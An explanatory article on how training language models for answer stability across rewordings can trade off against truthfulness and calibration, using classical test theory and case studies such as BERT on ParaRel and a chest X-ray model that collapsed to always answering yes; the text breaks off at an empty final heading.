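# When training language models for answer stability trades off against truthfulness and calibration

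## Stable, true and calibrated answers are different things

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. When people use one to answer questions, the answer depends on the exact wording of the question. Even the same wording may get different answers if asked twice, because most chat products draw each word at random from the probabilities that the model computes. Developers try to reduce this variation with *consistency training*, which is any training that rewards a model for giving the same answer across different wordings, repeated samples, or prompts with irrelevant cues added. Consistency is easy to reward because checking it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but this means that a model can also be rewarded for repeating a wrong answer.

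Take one question, which city is the capital of Australia, in four wordings, and three imaginary models:

| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| Which city is Australia's capital? | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
| Name the Australian capital. | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| Australia has its capital in which city? | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |

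Models A and B are both stable, but A is right and B is wrong. A wrong answer that a model repeats across all tested wordings is a *stable error*. Model C is unstable but right half the time. The *agreement rate*, the chance that two randomly chosen wordings get the same answer, is 100% for A and B and one in six for C. It therefore can't distinguish A from B, and it ranks B above C, although B is never right. Test designers in psychology have long separated stability from correctness, calling them reliability (how free scores are of random error) and validity (how well scores measure the right thing).

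All three patterns occur in real models. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, a Google model that fills in a blanked-out word. BERT filled in Cardiff for all three phrasings about the capital of Wales. It filled in Microsoft for all three phrasings about who made Yahoo! Messenger, although the product's name contains the correct answer. For the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it gave Amsterdam, which is correct, then Madagascar, then Luxembourg.

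### Three definitions

*Answer stability* means giving the same answer to a question, either across rewordings or across repeated samples. With random sampling turned off, a model will normally give the same answer to an identical prompt, but rewording the prompt can still change the answer. Elazar and colleagues defined consistency in the first sense, as invariance under meaning-preserving changes to the input, and stated that it does not require correct answers.

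*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the usual starting point for defining *truthfulness*, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a falsehood, so "I don't know" qualifies. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so the benchmark also scores informativeness. Truthfulness here concerns whether a model's assertions are correct, including whether it refrains from asserting what it does not know.

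Their benchmark also suggests where stable errors come from. Its 817 questions target *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that a model is likely to give because of the text it learned from. A popular misconception can surface however the question is phrased. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts, whereas a much larger share of errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, appeared only under some prompts. They mostly shuffled worked examples or answer options, and reworded questions on only a few of their benchmarks. One Med-HALT question concerned a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Meta's Llama 3 8B changed its choice of drug with the order of the options, while the version trained further to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. Shifting answers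 confuse people and erode trust, but they also warn users that an answer may be wrong. A repeated error spreads misinformation without that warning, even if the user asks again. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls high-confidence errors that recur across repeated samples "stubborn hallucinations".

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Pavlovic (2025) uses weather forecasts as an example in *Understanding Model Calibration*. Forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days they cover.

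A model can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. If Model B answers Sydney with 95% confidence each time, it is stable but untruthful and badly calibrated. Another model might answer Canberra to two wordings, decline the other two, and report only 50% confidence in answers that always turn out right. It is truthful but neither stable nor calibrated. A third might narrow every question down to two candidates, pick between them roughly at random at each rewording, and report 50% confidence. It is well calibrated because half its answers are right, but it is unstable and the other half of its answers are false.

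The most common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin and $n$ is the number of answers. Suppose a model gives five answers: three at 90% confidence, of which two are right, and two at 60%, both right. The gap is |0.667 − 0.9| = 0.233 in the upper bin and |1 − 0.6| = 0.4 in the lower, so the ECE is 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.4 = 0.30. The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over the answers. Lower is better. The same five answers score (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.16)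 / 5 = 0.23, and most of that comes from the one confident mistake. A model that put 50% on every answer would score 0.25.

The choice of bins can greatly change the ECE. If all five answers go into a single bin, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 80%, so the ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.02 even though the model has not changed. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) identifies this dependence on the number of bins as the problem with binned measures. It lists the Brier score among the *proper scoring rules*, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting its actual probability estimate.

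ECE can also be perfect for a model that gives every input the same answer with the same confidence. Pavlovic describes a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with 70% confidence, in a set where seven pictures in ten show cats. Its ECE is zero and its answers are perfectly stable, but its Brier score is 0.21. A second classifier that puts 95% on seven right answers and 40% on three wrong ones has a worse ECE, at 0.155, but a better Brier score, at about 0.05. Only the second gives a user any idea which answers to distrust. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, trained a small model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. On one dataset it behaved much like the cat classifier, labelling every pair "equivalent", and scored 100% for consistency and 68.4% for accuracy.

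### How much answers move with wording

People word the same question in different ways, and *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, notes that users generally prefer the less sensitive of two models even when both do equally well on benchmarks. Benchmarks, however, test only one wording of each question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of some 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then tested 34 models on them. The models' ranking hardly changed, but scores mostly fell: on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 did worse on the paraphrases than on the original text. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original wordings in training. Averaged over models, about 15–30% of questions drew two or more different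 answers, a *flip rate* counted by question.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest figures from 2026. It tested 13 models on free-form answers with random sampling off, and kept only paraphrases that passed two automatic checks for identical meaning. Up to 47% of questions received conflicting grades across wordings. For GPT-4.1 the share was 30% on SimpleQA (short factual questions), 21% on TruthfulQA, 15% on the GSM8K maths problems and 8% on the MATH-500 set. Average accuracy barely changes across wordings, because gains and losses cancel. Qwen3 1.7B got the same overall score on TruthfulQA from its answers to the original wording as from its majority results across paraphrases, yet the two differed on 23% of the questions. The rates for the factual tests are, if anything, too low, because answers there are graded only "correct", "incorrect"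 or "not attempted", so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

The same data show that a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. The most stable model on SimpleQA was Llama 3.1 8B, with conflicting grades on only 4% of questions. It answered about 1% of questions correctly and declined to answer nearly all the rest. GPT-4.1 was right on 38% of questions, and wrong on half of those in a subset for which Faghih and colleagues give a breakdown. By Lin and colleagues' definition, the smaller model is more truthful. Accuracy can also mislead. When Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a question to themselves before answering, GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose from 9% to 12%, which they count as an improvement. But its share of wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%, because it had largely stopped declining to answer.

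Newer models look steadier under light rewording. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others on logic questions. When a question was recast in the passive voice, 94–100% of answers were correct in both versions. Under heavier rewording, which stacked negations or turned "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P", GPT-5.4-mini got all five versions of a question right in only 60% of cases, despite 99% accuracy on the basic version. This measure counts a question only if every version is answered correctly, so it mixes stability with accuracy. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier model families gave the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, but ten pairs are too few to establish a rate.

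But logic puzzles and moral verdicts do not test recall of obscure facts, where GPT-4.1 wavered most. *AusClinBench* (2026), which covers current Australian clinical policy, comes closer to testing this. Its ten models were 67–93% consistent under paraphrase, but the test used only 15 items, and its scripts are not in the published test code. Trivial edits can still change answers. *perturber* (2026) documents cases in which a doubled space or a typo turned a right answer on a science test into a wrong one, but does not estimate how often this happens.

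Repeated sampling gives similar numbers. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran 270 prompts ten times on each model and counted a prompt as consistent if the ten answers supported one another more than not, which is a lenient standard. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of prompts and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. But two highly graded Claude answers on whether HTTPS makes a site safe contradicted each other. According to one, HTTPS guarantees encryption and domain validation; according to the other, it guarantees only encryption.

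### Training for agreement

A model that answers more consistently may also be more accurate. In Elazar and colleagues' data, the large version of BERT gave the same answer to both phrasings in 65% of pairs for facts it got right under at least one phrasing, and in 48% of pairs for facts it got wrong under every phrasing. Lunardi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and consistency among models above 15 billion parameters. Faghih and colleagues report that, in some cases, a model could answer a further 30% of questions correctly under some paraphrase. If training led the model to give those correct answers under every wording, it would become more truthful.

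Among Lunardi and colleagues' smaller models, however, the correlation was −0.51. Four of the weakest models have identical, near-chance scores on all six benchmarks, as would happen if each picked the same option number for every question. A correlation across existing models is also weak evidence of what happens when models are trained for agreement.

Elazar and colleagues tried it. They had built ParaRel, a hand-checked set of 328 phrasings for 38 relations such as "X was born in Y". They then trained the smaller BERT further on three relations with two penalties, or *losses*. An agreement loss grew with the difference between the model's predictions for two phrasings of one fact. The other was BERT's ordinary fill-in-the-blank loss, which they computed on the phrasings of those three relations, having found that this worked better than Wikipedia text. On 25 other relations they found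 the following, in per cent:

| | Agreement | Accuracy | Right under every phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 100.0 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| BERT before this training | 58.2 | 45.6 | 27.3 |
| Fill-in-the-blank loss only | 60.9 | 46.9 | 30.9 |
| Both losses | 64.0 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Agreement loss only | 80.8 | 16.9 | 9.1 |

Training with both the agreement loss and the ordinary loss raised agreement and accuracy, although the ordinary loss alone produced 1.3 of the 1.8 points of accuracy gained. With the agreement loss alone, agreement jumped, but accuracy fell below that of always guessing the most common answer. Elazar and colleagues interpret this to mean that the ordinary loss kept the model from losing what it had already learned.

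Later methods differ in the target they train each wording's answer to match. Suppose a model gives Canberra 80%, 40% and 30% under three wordings of the Australian question, and Sydney the remainder. *Matching two output distributions*, as Elazar and colleagues did, penalises any difference between the probabilities for a pair of wordings. The penalty is zero whenever the probabilities are the same under all three wordings, whether Canberra gets 80% or 0%. *Matching an average* pulls each wording toward the mean, here 50%, so disagreement between wordings becomes uncertainty under every wording. *Matching the majority answer* trains on the answer that most wordings favour, here Sydney, as if it were correct. Such a self-made label is called a *pseudo-label*. Carried far enough, this training drives Sydney toward 100% under every wording and the Brier score toward 1, the worst possible. If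 Canberra had led under two of the three wordings, the same training would have driven the score toward 0.

The majority answer is also not much more accurate than a single answer. In Faghih and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1's majority answer across paraphrases was right on 75.1% of TruthfulQA questions, against 76.3% for the original wording, and on SimpleQA both were right on 38%. None of the three targets contains information about which answer is correct unless the developer adds it from another source. Which of them can raise stability while leaving error unchanged or increasing it?

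## What test theory says about reliability without validity

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with questionnaires, which can give a person much the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. *Classical test theory*, their standard account of measurement error, can be used to calculate how much a gain in stability improves a measurement.

### True scores are not the truth

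Classical test theory treats each observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error, $X = T + E$. Despite its name, the true score is the average score a person would get over endless repetitions of the same test, whether or not that average reflects the trait the tester wants to measure. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos too high every morning, the extra two kilos are part of the true score, and only the variation from one morning to the next is error.

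Researchers can't repeat a test endlessly on the same person, because the person remembers it. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 textbook gave test theory its standard form, therefore used a thought experiment in which a Mr Brown answers the same question repeatedly and his memory of it is erased after each answer. Developers can routinely do the equivalent with a language model by asking a question a thousand times in separate conversations, so that no answer affects the next.

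Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and each repetition words the question differently. The three imaginary models asked for Australia's capital then have true scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. Model B, which always answered Sydney, has a true score of 0 and no random error. Model C's 0.5 is its chance of answering correctly when the wording is chosen at random. Faghih and colleagues similarly recommend treating correctness as a distribution over equivalent wordings.

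*Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores (their average squared distance from the mean) that comes from differences in true scores:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_X}=\frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T+\sigma^2_E}$$

Test theorists often express validity as the correlation between the observed score and whatever the test should measure, here knowledge, $K$. Random error has no relation to knowledge, so it adds nothing to the covariance of $X$ and $K$, but it does add to the variance of $X$. It follows that

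$$\text{corr}(X,K)=\text{corr}(T,K)\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Since no correlation exceeds 1, validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of a personality questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40. Its scores can't correlate above √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with anything, however close the underlying relationship is. This is only an upper limit, so high reliability doesn't guarantee high validity. Another of Lin's examples is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time but provides little information about the water's temperature.

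### Two ways to reach perfect reliability

Suppose many models take a test of factual questions, and their scores differ for three unrelated reasons. Differences in knowledge contribute a variance of 4. Differences in bias contribute 3, for example because some models favor the first answer option under every wording and gain or lose points as a result. Chance effects of the wording contribute another 3. The observed variance is 10, and 7 of it recurs under every wording, so reliability is 0.70. A test with that reliability could have a correlation with knowledge of up to √0.70 ≈ 0.84. The actual correlation is √(4/10) ≈ 0.63, because the bias raises reliability without reflecting knowledge.

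Training for agreement across wordings could then have either of these results:

| | Knowledge | Stable bias | Wording error | Reliability | Correlation with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Wording error removed | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Wording error made permanent | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Training for stability can remove the error caused by wording, in which case scores track knowledge more closely. It can also make that error permanent, if each model learns to answer every wording as it used to answer one arbitrary wording. Whatever luck the model had with that wording then applies to every wording. Its answers are no better than before, but they no longer vary with the wording, so reliability is perfect. A developer who measures only agreement can't tell which of the two has happened.

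Real training may fall in between. If training moved each wording's score to the average over four wordings, a quarter of the wording variance would remain as permanent bias, and the correlation would be 0.72. This calculation assumes that errors are unrelated across wordings and cancel out when averaged. That can happen with numerical scores, but not with answers such as "Canberra" and "Sydney", which can't be averaged.

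Correlation also misses any bias that affects all models equally. If a popular misconception lowered every model's score by ten points, neither of the last two columns would change. To find out whether a model's answers are true, a tester has to compare them with an answer key.

Removing all random error from a test may improve its predictions less than the ceiling reliability sets on validity suggests. In *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019) simulated lowering a test's reliability from 1 to 0.5 and measured how well its scores predicted an outcome in new cases. When true scores correlated with the outcome at 0.20 or 0.25, the prediction error hardly changed. When the correlation was 0.40, the error grew as reliability fell, and it grew more in larger samples. A weak predictor leaves most of the outcome unexplained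 even when it is free of noise. By the same logic, if a model's typical answers have little to do with the truth, making them more consistent gains little.

### Rewordings as parallel forms, repeated samples as retests

Testers estimate reliability either by giving people the same test twice (*test–retest*) or by giving them two versions designed to be interchangeable (*parallel forms*). Lin matches repeated runs of one prompt to retests, and prompts that differ only in wording to parallel forms. Cronbach (1947), in *Test "Reliability"*, warned that coefficients of stability over time and of equivalence between forms have different values and can't replace each other. With language models the two can differ greatly, because turning off random sampling makes answers more consistent across repeated runs but not across rewordings. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research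 in psychology* (2025) lists random sampling, tiny rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates as causes of inconsistency in language models, in place of the moods and fatigue that affect people.

The comparison is also imperfect in other ways. Reliability describes a population of test-takers, but a developer usually trains one model. The variance must then come from differences between questions, and the coefficient indicates how well the scores separate questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. If a model answered every question correctly under every wording, there would be no variance, and reliability would be undefined (0/0) even though the agreement rate would be 100%. The same is true of a model that is always wrong. Running one model a thousand times does not create a population of test-takers. Lin lists treating 1,000 outputs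 of one model as 1,000 participants among the threats to sound statistics, because it makes estimates look more precise than they are.

Classical theory also assumes that errors on parallel forms are unrelated. Paraphrases of one question tend to share its key terms, and often come from a single paraphrasing model, so several of them may mislead a model in the same direction. In the example above, suppose that one of the three units of wording error is common to all the paraphrases tested. That unit would be counted as true score, raising the estimated reliability from 0.70 to 0.80.

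Prompts treated as paraphrases may not be equivalent. Johnson (1950) presented evidence that when supposedly comparable forms of a test differ in content, the reliability coefficient tends to fall but the correlation with the trait does not. For example, "What is the capital of the Netherlands?" and "Where does the Dutch government sit?" might be mistaken for paraphrases, but the answers are Amsterdam and The Hague. A model that answers each question correctly gives different answers, and training it to give the same answer to both would make it wrong on one of them.

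Johnson concluded that such coefficients should not be used in the correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904. The correction estimates what the correlation between two measures would be without random error by dividing the observed correlation by the square roots of their reliabilities. An understated reliability inflates the estimate, and sampling error can inflate it too. For example, *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) describes two questionnaires on self-image that correlated at 0.57, with reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55. The corrected correlation is 1.03, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

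### The attenuation paradox

In 1954 the American psychologist Jane Loevinger argued that more reliability does not always help, contrary to the impression the square-root ceiling gives. She called a property of a test paradoxical if validity does not always rise with it. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, quotes her as saying "Reliability is paradoxical." Her name for the effect, the attenuation paradox, refers to the weakening of correlations by random error.

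Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, had already worked out the mathematics. He assumed that ability follows a bell curve, that all items are equally hard, and that the chance of passing an item rises smoothly with ability. For a test of 100 items, the total score tracked ability best when the correlation between items was below 0.3. If half of the test-takers pass each item, his assumptions give these figures:

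| Correlation between items | Reliability of total score | Correlation of total score with ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When a test's 100 items correlate perfectly, anyone who passes one passes them all, so the only possible totals are 0 and 100. The test separates the more able half from the other half without error, but it can't distinguish between people within each half, so the 100 items provide no more information than one would.

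Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, produced the same effect by changing the people instead of the items. He simulated a 40-item test on 1,000 groups of 114 people, varying the spread of ability between groups. Validity rose with reliability over most of the range. In the groups with the widest spread, validity fell while reliability kept rising, because the test compressed very different abilities into a narrow range of scores.

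Test theorists disagree about how much the attenuation paradox matters for ordinary tests. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954), Lord replied to Loevinger that the usual correlation coefficient was unsuitable because it measures straight-line relationships. With a coefficient that allows for curves, the paradox occurred in a smaller range of cases but did not vanish. He also thought that people greatly exaggerated its extent in real aptitude and achievement tests. Tucker accepted the result in theory but, according to Engelhard in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* (1993), considered it safer for item reliabilities to be too high than too low.

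The paradox carries over to paraphrases only in part. Test designers avoid near-duplicate items because they want to cover different parts of a subject, but paraphrases are supposed to be duplicates. If a model answers 100 different questions in five wordings each and agrees with itself perfectly across wordings, it can still get anywhere from 0 to 100 of the questions right. Agreement between paraphrases therefore does no harm in itself. Training for it does harm if it also makes the model give *different* questions the same answer, as with the classifier that labelled every pair of sentences "equivalent".

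Training for stability also removes useful information if the share of wordings that produce an answer indicates how likely that answer is to be correct. Suppose a model answers correctly under 90% of the wordings of one question, 60% of another and 40% of a third. Training it to give its majority answer every time changes these figures to 100%, 100% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 63% to 67%, but all three answers are now equally stable, so disagreement between wordings can no longer be used to identify the less certain second answer or the wrong third one. Some error-detection methods, such as semantic entropy, use a similar signal, the spread of repeated samples over different meanings.

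### Splitting the variance among questions, wordings and samples

Classical theory puts everything that varies between repetitions into one error term. *Generalizability theory*, an extension of it, estimates a separate variance for each source. For one model that answers many questions, each in its own set of wordings and with several samples per wording, the counterpart of reliability is

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sigma^2_q+\sigma^2_w/n_w+\sigma^2_s/(n_w n_s)}$$

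Here $\sigma^2_q$ is the variance between questions, $\sigma^2_w$ the variance between wordings of one question, and $\sigma^2_s$ the variance between samples of one wording. The score for each question is an average over $n_w$ wordings with $n_s$ samples of each. Suppose these variances are 7, 2 and 1. A single answer per question gives a coefficient of 0.70. Ten samples of one wording raise it only to 0.77, because they don't average out the variance between wordings. The same number of answers, spread over ten wordings with one sample each, raises it to 0.96. Neither plan separates the part of the 7 that is due to knowledge from the part due to bias that recurs under every wording.

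Evaluators have begun to use such calculations to plan tests of language models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, uses a related formula to decide whether an audit needs more repeated runs or more models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applies the theory to probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Only 0.8% of the variance in the reported number came from differences between models, and the coefficient for the usual design, with a single surrounding prompt, was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise the coefficient to only 0.021, while unlimited surrounding prompts would raise it to 0.541.

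In the same work, treating related wordings as independent also inflated the coefficient. The 36 surrounding prompts came from combining two sets of six. An analysis that treated them as 36 separate draws gave a coefficient of 0.629, while one that accounted for the combinations gave 0.257.

The wording of a prompt doesn't always matter much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three common prompting strategies and found that the choice between them, including its interaction with the choice of model, accounted for little variance relative to other sources. But three strategies are a small sample, and switching strategies is different from paraphrasing a question. In the test by Lunardi and colleagues, paraphrasing hardly changed the ranking of models. However, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites research by Mizrahi and colleagues in which 15 of 25 tasks had at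 least one pair of paraphrased prompts that produced broadly opposite rankings of models. *GYROval* itself used a single form of prompt, so its error margins cover only the choice of questions.

Such estimates can be very imprecise when they are based on few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models on four benchmarks under four scaffolds (the software and prompts around a model). The coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another. If that estimate is right, a single "safety" score averages several different things, and repeating the measurement will not change that.

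### What else a valid score has to do

A *construct* is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or safety. *Construct validity* is the extent to which scores support a claim about such a trait. The idea goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) divides construct validity into several kinds of evidence. These include *convergent validity*, which means that a measure correlates with established measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validity*, which means that it doesn't also pick up other constructs.

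One of their examples is software that American health systems use to select patients for extra care. It predicts future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, and in one system only 18% of the selected patients were Black. More precise cost predictions wouldn't have fixed this, because the software would still have been predicting costs instead of need.

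Agreement rates can fail in the same way. To serve as evidence of knowledge, agreement should rise with accuracy, and it shouldn't rise merely because a model refuses to answer, as Llama 3.1 8B mostly did on SimpleQA.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested the stability and validity of standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They gave the questionnaires to 17 models, then set the models related tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advising on moral dilemmas. Answers were acceptably stable when the researchers reworded items slightly or changed the final punctuation, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another much as theory predicts, yet none of the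 questionnaires predicted behaviour on its related task. For sexism and racism the correlations with behaviour were negative, so models with worse questionnaire scores tended to show less bias in practice. This looks like an example of the false sense of security that Jacobs and Wallach warn can come from agreement between measures that nobody has properly validated.

Lin sees a deeper problem with giving language models tests designed for humans. On one influential account, a measure is valid only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. Anxiety in humans presupposes a body and a lasting self, and researchers have not established that language models have anything comparable. A model may also have learned a bias from its training text and show it in every test, which makes its scores, in Lin's words, "reproducible yet invalid". The objection about missing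 traits has less force for factual questions, because a tester can check a model's answer about the capital of Australia without assuming anything about the model's psychology. The objection about learned bias still applies in full, as the imitative falsehoods in TruthfulQA show.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects to the statistics themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, graded short science answers against checklists of ten points, and Zhu knew the correct verdict on every point. KR-20, a reliability coefficient that reflects how closely the checklist points agree in ranking the answers, was 0.522 for the model's verdicts on 180 answers and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, although the model got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. In simulations with that same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the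 answers differed in quality. A low coefficient could therefore simply mean that the answers were similar in quality.

The near-match was partly a coincidence. If the model had made mistakes at the same rates but at random, KR-20 would have fallen to 0.47 on average. Its actual mistakes clustered within particular questions and answers, which raised KR-20 back to 0.52, so some of its errors were regular enough to be counted as true score. Zhu concludes that any claim about the model itself requires either correct labels or varied instructions. Varying the instructions would show whether the model's verdicts depend on the wording, but only correct labels could show that it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers and rejected just 0.1% of those that were present.

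## A medical image model that agreed with itself by always answering yes

Elazar and colleagues found that BERT lost most of its accuracy when they trained it on agreement alone. An experiment on chest X-rays failed in the same way, and it is easier to analyse because the model had only two possible answers. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. They used 158 yes/no questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The correct answer was yes for exactly half of the questions.

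The model's *margin* is the log probability it gives to "Yes" minus the log probability it gives to "No". A positive margin means the model answers yes. The flip rate is the share of questions on which rewording changes the sign of the margin. Before any training, it was 14.6% (23 of 158). The margin can also move a long way without crossing zero, so Sadanandan and Behzadan recorded the size of the change, which averaged 1.63.

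In one extreme case in *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), the margin was 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) and −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?" on the same X-ray. If yes and no are the only options, the probability of yes fell from 99.98% to 35%. The researchers split the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features and found one that jumped from 0 to 268 between the two wordings. It seemed to respond to how a question was framed. Cancelling that jump raised the margin from −0.625 to 2.0, which restored the yes but recovered only 28% of the shift. The same intervention fully reversed 23 of 158 flipped answers.

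### A loss with no correct answer in it

The first attempt at a fix penalised any difference between the model's probabilities for the two wordings. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities of yes under the original question and the paraphrase, and $P$ and $P'$ the full yes/no distributions. The penalty is the *symmetric KL divergence*:

$$L_{\text{agree}}=\tfrac12\bigl[D(P\,\|\,P')+D(P'\,\|\,P)\bigr]$$

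$$D(P\,\|\,P')=p\log\frac{p}{p'}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p'}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, measures how far one distribution is from another, and averaging both directions treats the two wordings alike. With only two answers, the terms collect into a simpler form, where $m$ and $m'$ are the margins:

$$L_{\text{agree}}=\tfrac12\,(p-p')(m-m')$$

For the pleural effusion pair this gives ½ × 0.651 × 9.375 ≈ 3.05. The margin always rises with $p$, so the loss is never negative, and it reaches zero exactly when $p=p'$. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. Four imaginary models, each giving the same probabilities under both wordings, therefore get the same perfect score on a balanced set of questions. The last column gives the *cross-entropy*, a penalty that does use the correct answer. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to that answer, here added up over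 the two wordings:

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right every time, 99% confident | 100% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Puts 50% on each answer | 50% | 0 | 1.39 |
| Always yes, 99% confident | 50% | 0 | 4.62 |
| Wrong every time, 99% confident | 0% | 0 | 9.21 |

MedGemma initially answered 84% of the questions correctly, and Sadanandan and Behzadan expected that training it to agree with itself would move it toward the correct answers. After one pass through the training data, it answered yes to every question, whatever the X-ray showed, and its accuracy fell to about 50%.

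The researchers suggest that ignoring the input is the easier way to make two answers match. That is plausible, but the loss is no lower for a constant yes than for a constant no or for being right every time. They report seeing the collapse in early experiments but give no repeat runs, so it is unknown how often it would happen. With the same loss, a safety classifier's risk scores could also drift upward together under every wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains such classifiers toward a shared target chosen to be more conservative than a plain average.

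Supporters of consistency training accept the problem. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimise language models for self-consistency much more widely, but recommend combining this training with a loss based on correct data or rewards "to prevent trivial solutions".

### Adding the correct labels

The repair added the cross-entropy for both wordings to the agreement loss, with equal weight. Where $y$ is the correct answer,

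$$L=L_{\text{agree}}-\log P(y)-\log P'(y)$$

Sadanandan and Behzadan trained on 500 labelled pairs of wordings. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model as it is and trains a small set of added weights, here about 0.1% of the total. They placed these weights in layers 15 to 19 of the model's 34, around the feature they had found. Besides the Boston questions, they tested the result on 250 balanced questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection that played no part in the training:

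| | MIMIC-CXR before | MIMIC-CXR after | PadChest before | PadChest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 14.6% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Average change in margin | 1.63 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

The trained model answered yes to 76 of the Boston questions and no to 82, so it had not collapsed to a single answer. The fall in flips, from 23 to 7, is unlikely to be chance. The model gave three fewer correct answers, which is not a statistically significant change, but accuracy may still have shifted. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 6. The three-point gain on PadChest could also easily be chance. Two of the PadChest figures, 7.8% and 69.4%, come to 19.5 and 173.5 of the 250 questions, and the paper does not explain the halves.

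Before training, the model got 25 of the 158 questions wrong and flipped on 23. Afterwards it got 28 wrong and flipped on 7. Assuming that accuracy refers to the original wording, the trained model repeated at least 21 of its 28 errors under every rewording. Before training, that number could have been anywhere from 2 to 25, because the paper doesn't report which of the flipped questions the model had got wrong. So the training may have made many errors stable or hardly any. Either way, a doctor who checked the trained model by rephrasing questions would see its answer change on at most 7 of the 28 it got wrong.

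### Calibration and use of the image

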